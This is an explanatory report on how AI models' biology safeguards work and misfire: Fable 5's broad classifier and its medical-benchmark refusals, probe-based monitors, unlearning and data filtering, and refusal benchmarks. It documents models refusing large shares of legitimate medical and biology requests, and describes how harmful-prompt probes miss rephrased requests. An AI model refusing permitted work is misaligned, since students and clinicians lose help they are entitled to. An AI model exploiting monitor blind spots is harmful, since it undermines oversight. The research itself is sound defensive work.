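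By August, the blocking had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. One observer said that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions in the middle of a task.

### How could the average be under 5%?

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards could block nearly all of biology and still trigger this rarely, because most people use Fable for something else. The following numbers are invented.

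| Subject of session | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| Everything else | 970 | 10 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 39 | 3.9% |

If biology makes up 3% of sessions, blocking all of them raises the overall fallback rate by only three percentage points, but a biology tutor's students would get a fallback almost every time.

Independent tests found the same pattern. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions set by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI scored Fable once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely lowered Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond,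 a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable from second place to 94th.

### Refusals on medical questions

The most detailed outside study was *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by researchers at the University of Georgia. The team gave Fable eight sets of medical questions and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. They published the study in July, before the retraining. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable had returned to public use on 1 July, after the export control order.

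| Question set | Task | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MedQA | Answer medical licensing questions | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Answer a question from a research abstract | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA (text) | Answer specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA (images) | The same, with medical images | 400 | 8.0% |
| PathVQA | Describe or interpret images of tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
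| RareBench | Suggest diagnoses for rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Fable refused nothing in the other two sets, which were about radiology. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text set.

On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones came from Step 1 of the American licensing exam, which covers the basic science that students learn before they treat patients. These figures imply that Fable refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the others. On the image questions in MedXpertQA, it refused about 29% in basic science and 4% elsewhere.

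A classifier built to catch biology might well behave like this, since a question about a patient's treatment looks like medicine, while a question about the structure of an antibody looks like biology. But students most need explanations of basic science. The refused questions weren't especially hard, either. Fable failed to answer 258 MedQA questions correctly, mostly because it refused them, and all three other models answered 215 of these correctly.

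Each RareBench question lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable refused 1,115 of the 1,122 questions. Okonkwo and colleagues retried the refused cases with plainer wording to test whether the prompt's description of the model as a clinical support system had caused the refusals. Fable still refused 1,011 of the cases.

Fable refused 99.7% of cases in a group dominated by severe metabolic disorders of childhood, and 48.8% in a group where the cases it answered were mostly adult autoimmune disease. These rates almost certainly come from the second attempt, although the paper presents them as results for the original wording. The evidence is that the refusals in the paper's four groups of cases add up to exactly 1,011. With the original wording, Fable refused nearly every case, whatever the disease.

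### What caused the refusals?

Okonkwo and colleagues could not identify the cause from outside the company. They suggested that either the biology classifier was acting well beyond its stated scope or Anthropic had another safeguard it had not described. They understood the classifier's scope to be dual-use content that could help malicious actors, and found their refusal rates hard to reconcile with an average below 5% of sessions.

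The biology classifier is the likelier explanation. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that Fable would fall back on most biology and chemistry requests, which would include questions about antibodies and physiology. The 5% average covers all subjects, so it doesn't conflict with much higher rates on medical exams. It is still unclear why Fable refused almost every rare disease case but only a fifth of the questions about research abstracts. Okonkwo and colleagues asked each question only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Fable answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder, and refused the third.

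Their other puzzling result was that no backup model answered the refused questions. Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 would handle flagged requests, but the system's records named Fable 5 on all 1,945 refused questions. A setting probably explains this. Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically. On the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model, a flagged request is refused unless the customer has enabled fallback to another model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. A message from Anthropic's developer account, quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, also describes flagged API requests as refusals. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API and don't mention enabling fallback, so their result is what the default setting would produce.

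This default matters to deployers because a school's AI tutor would normally use the API. If the tutor's supplier had overlooked the setting, a pupil who asked about mitochondria would get no answer, whereas in Anthropic's app the pupil would get an explanation from Opus 4.8.

### The August retraining

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier to match, and announced the narrower version on 7 August.

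The announcement explains the change with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right. Dual-use requests are just to the left of the clearly harmful ones. A "safety margin" to the left of those contains requests that are very likely harmless but that Anthropic may block anyway. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary. In June the boundary was so far to the left that the classifier blocked even requests that were almost certainly harmless. In August the boundary moved to the right, but the classifier still blocked some of the safety margin.

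The margin exists because a classifier cannot place every request accurately. If the boundary were exactly where dual-use requests begin, a dangerous request that looked slightly more innocent than it was would get through. With the boundary further to the left, the classifier can misjudge a request slightly and still block it.

A developer could move the boundary to the right by accepting more risk. It could also improve the classifier, so that it misclassifies fewer requests and a narrower margin gives the same protection. Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. The diagram is an illustration with no measurements, so it can't confirm this. It also makes the original block look tidier than it was. Explaining what mitochondria do is far from dual-use research, yet Fable's first classifier blocked it.

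In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could give clinicians more support. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

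These categories could still affect education and farming. A university virology course falls mostly within a restricted field, and a farm adviser may need some toxicology to answer a question about pesticide poisoning. Anthropic presumably meant to allow simple questions on both, but it named only broad fields in the announcement, so a deployer would have to test which questions are blocked.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

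Anthropic used the retrained biology safeguards for Fable 5.1, released in September, as well as for Fable 5. In August, it had said that biology fallbacks in general fell by 85%. For Fable 5.1, it described the improvement more narrowly, saying that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is the accurate one, the figure doesn't show how often professional biologists' questions fall back. Anthropic continued to send questions about life sciences research to its Opus models.

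Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that biology blocks were about 40% lower than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of Anthropic's products. If the two reductions could be combined, 100 biology fallbacks in June would have become 15 in August and nine in November. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different tests and may count different kinds of request.

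Most biology research tasks still go to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Was the broad block justified?

Anthropic's tests had found that Fable could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, and its classifier could not yet precisely separate dangerous biology from harmless biology. A narrow block would have risked a catastrophe, and delaying the release would have withheld the model from everyone. The original classifier, with its broad block, was also in public use for only about 40 days, because the export control order took Fable offline for almost three weeks.

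With the fallback, the block hurt students much less than it would have if their questions had simply been refused. Opus 4.8 answered 95.0% of the MedQA questions correctly, while Fable correctly answered 96.6% of those it didn't refuse, so a student whose question went to Opus lost very little accuracy.

Clinicians had more to lose from the block. On MedXpertQA's specialist text questions, Fable scored 66.1% on those it answered, while Opus 4.8 scored 52.7% on the full set. On questions with images, the scores were 80.2% and 62.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the questions Fable refused may have been harder or easier than average, but the gaps are large. Researchers fared worst because the block denied them Fable's improvements in their own field. Anthropic's access programme for biologists had only just enrolled its first participants by September.

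The main argument against the block is that stopping elementary questions added almost no safety in itself, because Opus 4.8 explained the same material in full, as does any textbook. The classifier blocked these questions only because it could not reliably distinguish them from dangerous ones. A few weeks of rewriting and retraining removed most of the fallbacks, which suggests that Anthropic could have avoided many of them by doing this work before launch. The broad block seems defensible as a temporary measure in Anthropic's own apps, where another model answered, but it is harder to defend for API customers, who received refusals by default.

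It is less clear whether the narrower block is as safe as the original. The 85% reduction in fallbacks is an improvement only if the classifier still catches dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, and Pogorelec reports that the company said Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. But Anthropic's August announcement gave no figure for missed dangerous requests before or after the change. If the share of dangerous requests caught had fallen from 99% to 97%, for example, the classifier would have missed three times as many, and users would have noticed only that Fable was more helpful.

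## Do a model's internals separate dangerous knowledge from benign?

Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology block by rewriting its rules and retraining a classifier to apply them. There might be a quicker way if models already represent the difference between dangerous and harmless biology in their activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. A developer could then use the activations to tell the two apart, or delete the dangerous knowledge from the model, and researchers have tried both.

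### How a linear probe works

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), gives a score near 1 for a large positive total and near 0 for a large negative one. Developers fit the weights and the constant to labelled texts, as they do when they train a text classifier, but the language model doesn't change.

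Suppose a toy model has only two activations. The first is 1 if a request is about pathogens and 0 if it isn't, and the second is 1 if the user wants instructions. (A real model has thousands in each layer, and few have such a tidy meaning.) A probe with weights of 4 and 4 and a constant of −6 gives these scores:

| Request | Pathogens | Instructions | Total | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Why does flu spread in winter? | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
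| How do I bake bread? | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Instructions for altering a virus | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

This is a crude hazard line, and it would also give 0.88 to a vaccine technician's request for help with a failed batch. If all the harmless training examples had been about cooking or football, training could instead have produced weights of 6 and 0 and a constant of −3. That probe would sort its training examples perfectly, because it scores every request about pathogens at 0.95 and everything else at 0.05, but it would also score the pupil's question about flu at 0.95. A developer who tested it only on examples like those in training would not notice that it was detecting the subject rather than the danger.

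### A probe as the first check

Probes are attractive because they add very little computation, since they read activations the language model already computes to write an answer. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic estimates that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

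Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers++, which it described in January 2026, around such a probe. The probe scores each exchange continuously while Claude writes its answer. Anthropic trained it on averages over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a flag. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the user's message and the answer together. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

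Averaging their scores helps because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

Anthropic tried the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

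The paper compares four designs, with the cost of the oldest set at 100:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the single classifier for the whole exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. It also presents the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. The drop is smaller when measured against Anthropic's own rerun of the older design, which refused 0.073%. Two of the designs that use more computing also refused less than the one with the probe,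 so the probe's main benefit is that it reduces computing.

The probe alone also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Anthropic gives no figure for this, so the 0.05% figure for general traffic is little help in estimating how often a biology class's requests would be flagged.

### What has the probe learned?

According to Anthropic's summary, when Claude processes a dubious request, its activations contain patterns that reflect something like "this seems harmful". The extra flags on ordinary science suggest that these patterns may also reflect the request's subject, or just its wording.

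Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters to separate harmful prompts from everyday instructions. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections, but their accuracy on harmful prompts from other collections was between 0% and 43%. They still recognised most harmless prompts from an unfamiliar collection, so their main failure was missing harmful prompts phrased differently from those in training.

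They then rewrote the harmful prompts so that only the meaning changed, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When the team rephrased the sentences more freely, most of the errors disappeared. In another test, the probes flagged 40–80% of safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a program. A simple statistical method that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, so high accuracy on that data is not evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording.

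These probes were fairly weak, though, because each was trained on one collection of harmful prompts and read the activations at a single point in the text. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 collections and held out each in turn for testing. They measured how well the probes ranked malicious prompts above benign ones, without fixing a threshold. In a related test on two of their three models, probes ranked a malicious prompt from a source not used in training above a benign one 93% and 96% of the time. A probe can rank prompts well and still classify them badly if the threshold that suited the old data is wrong for the new data. This may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

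For the third model the figure was only 74%, but it rose to 93% when David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it. On two of the models, asking for the labels "A" or "B" improved the overall ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. Their results suggest that varied training data can produce a signal that carries over to new sources, but the collections contain general misuse and attempts to manipulate models, so the signal might have little to do with dangerous biology.

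### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has used probes in its products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Safe and dangerous knowledge overlap in computer security, as they do in biology, because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared a plain linear probe with several more elaborate ones, one of which they selected for further study.

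| Test | Plain linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% |

The plain probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over the whole text, so one dangerous sentence barely changes the average when the rest of the prompt is hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This solved most of the problem without training on long prompts.

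The last two rows matter more for a tutor. Even the better probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, although its training data included harmless security questions. The problem isn't limited to probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that read the text itself, had a wider gap, flagging 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 14.1% of harmless security questions. Google also accepted this problem on purpose. The formula that Kramár and colleagues used to compare classifiers counts a mistake on an ordinary prompt 25 times as much as one on a harmless security question. That weighting is sensible for a general assistant, but a company that sells a security course would want nearly the opposite.

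Error was lowest when the probe classified the clear cases and a language model checked the uncertain 8%, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic also found that a second check helped.

### Inside biology and chemistry

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included Anthropic staff, comes closest to testing whether a model's internals separate dangerous knowledge from benign. Earlier probes often reacted to a few alarming words. For example, when a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too derivative as the name of a fictional disease, a probe of the kind used in Constitutional Classifiers++ flags the question. Earlier training data already included plenty of harmless science, so the team changed how the probe combines its evidence. The new probe averages the eight highest-scoring passages so that no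 single one dominates, and its training penalises sudden spikes in harmless text. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, it caught about 36% more harmful ones than earlier probes.

He and colleagues tested the probes on two sets of biology data. In the first, the harmless examples were ordinary chat on any subject. In the second, harmful and harmless conversations were both about biology. The scores below are for probes on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They are roughly the average recall across false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

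| Probe | Harmful biology against ordinary chat | Harmful biology against harmless biology |
|---|---:|---:|
| He and colleagues' design | 96.0% | 68.3% |
| Google's design, retrained | 93.4% | 19.6% |

Both probes performed very well when the subject of an example indicated whether it was harmful, but worse when it didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the harmful examples in the first set came from people trying to get past safeguards, and their unusual phrasing may have made them easier to detect. But the drop in performance was very large, and it appeared with all three of the main models the team tested.

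Chemistry gave a similar result. He et al.'s probe on Llama 3.1 scored 99.9% when the harmless examples were school and college science exam questions, but only 68.0% when they were chemistry questions that real users had asked a chatbot. Exam questions have a recognisable format, which probably made them easy to tell apart from dangerous ones. A chemistry tutor's pupils will mostly write like the chatbot users.

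To isolate the effect of vocabulary, the team also placed about 64 alarming biological terms in innocent settings, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and questions about word origins. Every probe, along with a classifier trained on text, did worse on the resulting 448 prompts than on the main biology tests. Most probes also flagged players who wanted advice on a computer game about spreading a disease. He and colleagues acknowledge that their design still performs worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms, which can resemble sustained planning.

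*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a smaller study, looked at refusal instead of harm. It examined a Google model with 2 billion parameters using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many simpler features. Features associated with refusing were active in 82 of 100 benign biology requests, even though the model answered them. DeLeeuw suggests that these features may detect biology rather than hazard.

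The features seem to have been active in almost every answer the model gave, whatever the level of danger: 82 of 84 answers to benign requests, all 76 to dual-use ones and all 33 to hazardous ones. The raw counts fall as the danger rises because they include only requests that the model answered, and it answered fewer of the dangerous ones. All 300 requests were about biology, so the features may not even be specific to that subject. The study raises a good question but can't answer it, because DeLeeuw built the tool in a weekend and chose the features by a statistical test without confirming what they represent.

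### Removing the dangerous material

A developer could also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, leaving less for a classifier to catch. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and change them, so the developer can't ensure that a classifier stays in place. But removal might also damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring science, which a tutor needs.

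Early work mostly used unlearning, which alters a model after training. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published WMDP, a benchmark whose biology questions cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. They also introduced an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text while trying to preserve them on other text. WMDP became a standard test, but its scores need careful interpretation because O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right.

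Unlearning also tends to be easy to reverse. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used Li's method to make a small model forget biology, then trained it on biology again. It recovered its old performance after 13 million tokens, while models that had never seen the labelled biology articles needed 85 to 92 million. The unlearned model had evidently kept much of its knowledge of biology.

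O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data instead. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on a filtered one. Their filter used a list of terms, such as "pathogen", drawn from scientific documents related to biological threats. For the main part of training, they deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the collection. For the final part, they tried two versions of the filter. The stricter one again deleted every document the list caught, 9.36% of the total. The other used a classifier to check those documents and deleted only 4.96% of the total, keeping almost half of what the list had caught. The classifier still flagged many harmless documents, since Shilov and colleagues report that its precision was 44% at a recall of 98%.

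The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder form of the WMDP biology test, in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, which is impressive for such a blunt filter, and describe the effects on general abilities as minor. They counted 53 of the 57 subjects in a general exam as unrelated. They put school and college biology in a separate group, and left ordinary virology and medical genetics out of both groups because these overlap too much with the hazardous questions. The study therefore doesn't show what filtering does to the subjects closest to the hazardous material.

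The filtered models still did well on questions about hazardous knowledge when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filter seems to have removed facts without removing the ability to use them. A tutor built on such a model could presumably explain a virology chapter that the teacher uploaded, but it could also explain a dangerous document.

### Confining biology to removable parts

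Filtering fails if it misses documents, because the model learns from them. Another approach reserves part of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. Training on text about that subject can change only those weights. The model also trains on text about other subjects with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

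*Gradient Routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) tried an early version on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, using 20 virology-related words or parts of words to choose what went into the reserved part. After deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.182 on hazardous biology and 0.032 on general educational text. The damage was fairly well targeted, but general educational text covers everything from history to algebra, so a small average increase there could hide a larger one in microbiology.

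Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic through its fellowship programme, tested how removing biology from a model affects its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology using the method with reserved weights. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, or of knowledge about the neighbouring subjects, this method removed more biology than either way of filtering the articles. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

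A developer can remove one subject from a small model with less damage to neighbouring subjects than filtering causes. However, Shilov and colleagues removed *all* biology, including photosynthesis. They used Wikipedia's subject categories, which don't sort topics by danger. Their method might help enforce a subject limit, but removing all biology would leave a biology tutor unable to teach the subject.

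One of their side experiments hints that models group related knowledge without being told to. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and reserved some weights for Spanish. When they left part of the Spanish text unlabelled, so that it could change any weight, it still mostly changed the reserved ones. Larger models separated the two languages more, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. The result may not extend to dangerous biology, because Spanish and English differ in almost every word, while a vaccine protocol and a weapons protocol may share most of their words. If it did extend, a developer could label a few clear examples of dangerous text, and training would store most of the rest in the reserved weights.

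### Why did Kimi keep its hacking skills?

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model than any in these experiments. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept more than four fifths of the improvement.

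Hacking depends heavily on understanding how programs work and where they fail. A model also learns this from ordinary code and from advice on fixing it, so deleting descriptions of attacks doesn't remove it. The biology filter had an easier target, because the WMDP questions mostly ask for specific facts, and a model usually can't produce a fact it has never read. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best on precise knowledge like this, which comes from a small share of documents.

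These results don't establish that filtering works for biology and fails for computing, because the models differ enormously in size and ability, and Moonshot may have removed less. The tests also differed, with one measuring recall and the other skill. A strong model might work out some of the missing biology from the harmless biology it still has, as Kimi apparently could with hacking. Results from a 6.9-billion-parameter model that its makers describe as uncompetitive can't show whether a strong model would do this. Developers that rely on filtering should therefore test what the finished model can do as well as which facts it has lost.

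### Is there a natural boundary?

None of these experiments found a natural boundary between dangerous and benign knowledge, one that appears in a model's internals before anyone supplies labels and holds for hazards the researchers had not thought of. In every case people first defined what counted as dangerous, with a constitution, a benchmark or a list of subjects, and then trained something to follow that definition. A developer could train one probe on the American research policy of 2012 and another on the policy of 2026, and the two would divide the same activations differently. A probe is much like a text classifier in that it applies a rule somebody chose, though it does so with less compute and makes somewhat different mistakes. It also can't tell an immunology student from a person planning harm if both send identical words, because the model computes the same activations for them.

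A weaker boundary, based on what the user wants, might still be possible. Many requests reveal the user's aim, and a capable model may represent it more clearly than the alarming words around it. He et al. found some support for this in chemistry, where their probe's score rose from 76% to 80% as the underlying model grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Probes on the largest current models may do better still. A convincing test would train a probe on some biological hazards and try it on others, include harmless requests that use the same vocabulary, and use labels that experts had agreed on. A high score on that test would be much better evidence than a score of 99% when the harmless examples are exam questions or everyday chat.

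## How often do current models refuse the wrong questions?

A classifier's error rate describes only one part of a finished product. Whether a biology student gets an answer also depends on how the developer trained the model and what other filters the product has. In 2026, three research groups tested these parts together by sending models a mix of legitimate and dangerous requests and counting the refusals. They reached quite different conclusions about how often models refuse legitimate requests.

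### Three ways to count refusals

BioTIER has 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks and always answer the other 144. Between April and June, Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. They counted a block by a provider's filter as a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for.

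The models refused from 5.6% to 96.4% of the dangerous prompts. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the dangerous prompts than any other model, but also refused 23.7% of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%. SecureBio concludes that over-refusal is "a minority failure mode" for most generally available models.

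*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set describe the same task in similar words, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the target changes. The benign target is an ordinary human protein. The borderline target comes from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. The dual-use target is a toxin or comes from an even more tightly controlled organism. If a model answers the benign prompt but refuses the dual-use one, the target is the likely reason, because little else has changed.

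Weidener and colleagues gave each prompt to 19 models five times. They counted a response as a strict refusal if the model declined or answered a different question. Across all three versions, the strict refusal rate ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and can open files and run software. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and agent software tested refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, one of the benchmark's creators, says of using AI for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration".

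| Benchmark | Format | Legitimate requests refused | Dangerous or dual-use requests refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BioTIER | Single questions | About 0–24% | 6–96% |
| RefusalBench | Single research requests | 0–92% | 0–100% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Agent tasks | 7–74% | 1–62% |

### Youden's J

Refusing everything gives perfect recall, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of good judgement. Youden's *J*, a measure also used for medical tests, takes both kinds of request into account:

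*J* = *r* − *f*

Here *r* is recall, the share of dangerous requests the model refuses, and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses. A perfect model has a *J* of 1. A model that refuses everything or nothing has a *J* of 0, because *r* and *f* are equal. A negative *J* means the model refuses harmless requests more often than dangerous ones.

Weidener and colleagues calculated *J* from the benign and dual-use versions of their prompts. These are some of their results:

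| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | *J* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model but barely distinguished between the versions. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused about half as many prompts and had the highest *J* of all 19 models.

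The two Claude models show how a stricter policy can make *J* worse. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so refusing more prompts could not improve the score on this test. Opus 4.7 may be harder to trick, but the test didn't measure that.

*J* weights the two kinds of mistake equally, but a developer may consider one worse. Grok 4.20 answered nearly one in five dual-use prompts and Opus 4.6 answered none, so a company that thinks answering even one dangerous request could be catastrophic could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6 despite its lower score. But if each model received 10,000 requests like these, ten of them dangerous, Opus 4.6 would refuse about 3,300 harmless ones and Grok about 300.

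The score also depends on which requests count as dangerous. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench all ask for help with what looks like legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't confirm whether refusing these prompts is correct. They also wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused those 96% of the time, so its *J* would be 0.92 instead of 0.13 if they were the requests counted as dangerous.

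The paper mainly uses the dual-use prompts to calculate *J*, but the live leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses the 15 clearly dangerous prompts, so the two scores measure different things. The leaderboard also covers some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the benign prompts. That is fewer than Opus 4.7 refused, although partly different panels of AI judges assessed the two models.

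Counting refusals also misses partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64% of the dual-use prompts incompletely, with explicit caveats. Nine of the 18 leading models in the study refused fewer than half of these prompts but gave partial help on at least a tenth of them. Some of these replies may be general explanations of the kind OpenAI's safe completions aim for, and others may be full procedures with a warning attached. Weidener and colleagues have not yet checked which are which.

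### Why do the benchmarks disagree?

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. In RefusalBench, 13 of the 19 models refused no more than 6% of the benign prompts, which fits SecureBio's conclusion. The high rates come from the other six models, four of which are Anthropic's. In BioSecBench-Refusal, half of the 16 combinations used a Claude model. SecureBio tested many older and more permissive models, which makes over-refusal look rarer.

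The same model can get very different results on different sets of prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 21.3% of BioTIER's harmless prompts and 76.6% of RefusalBench's. GPT-5.5 refused at most about 2% of BioTIER's and 57.9% of RefusalBench's. Both teams tested these models in May 2026, so the date of testing is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

The difference between questions and agent tasks doesn't explain them either, because BioTIER and RefusalBench both use single requests. One refusal in the middle of a long agent task can make the whole task fail. But in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on biological work, refusals were rare when the task was to program a liquid-handling laboratory robot, and only GPT-5.4 refused any attempts.

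Filters that act before the model reasons about a request are a more promising explanation. In BioSecBench-Refusal, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. RefusalBench has similar evidence for Anthropic. Almost all of the Claude models' refusals (99.8%) had the same stated reason, which suggests a few standard messages rather than a fresh decision each time. Changing the instructions before the prompts changed the Claude models' overall refusal rates by less than seven percentage points. The rates for the three models from other developers in that experiment changed by 27 to 87 points, mostly when the instructions were to refuse if in doubt.

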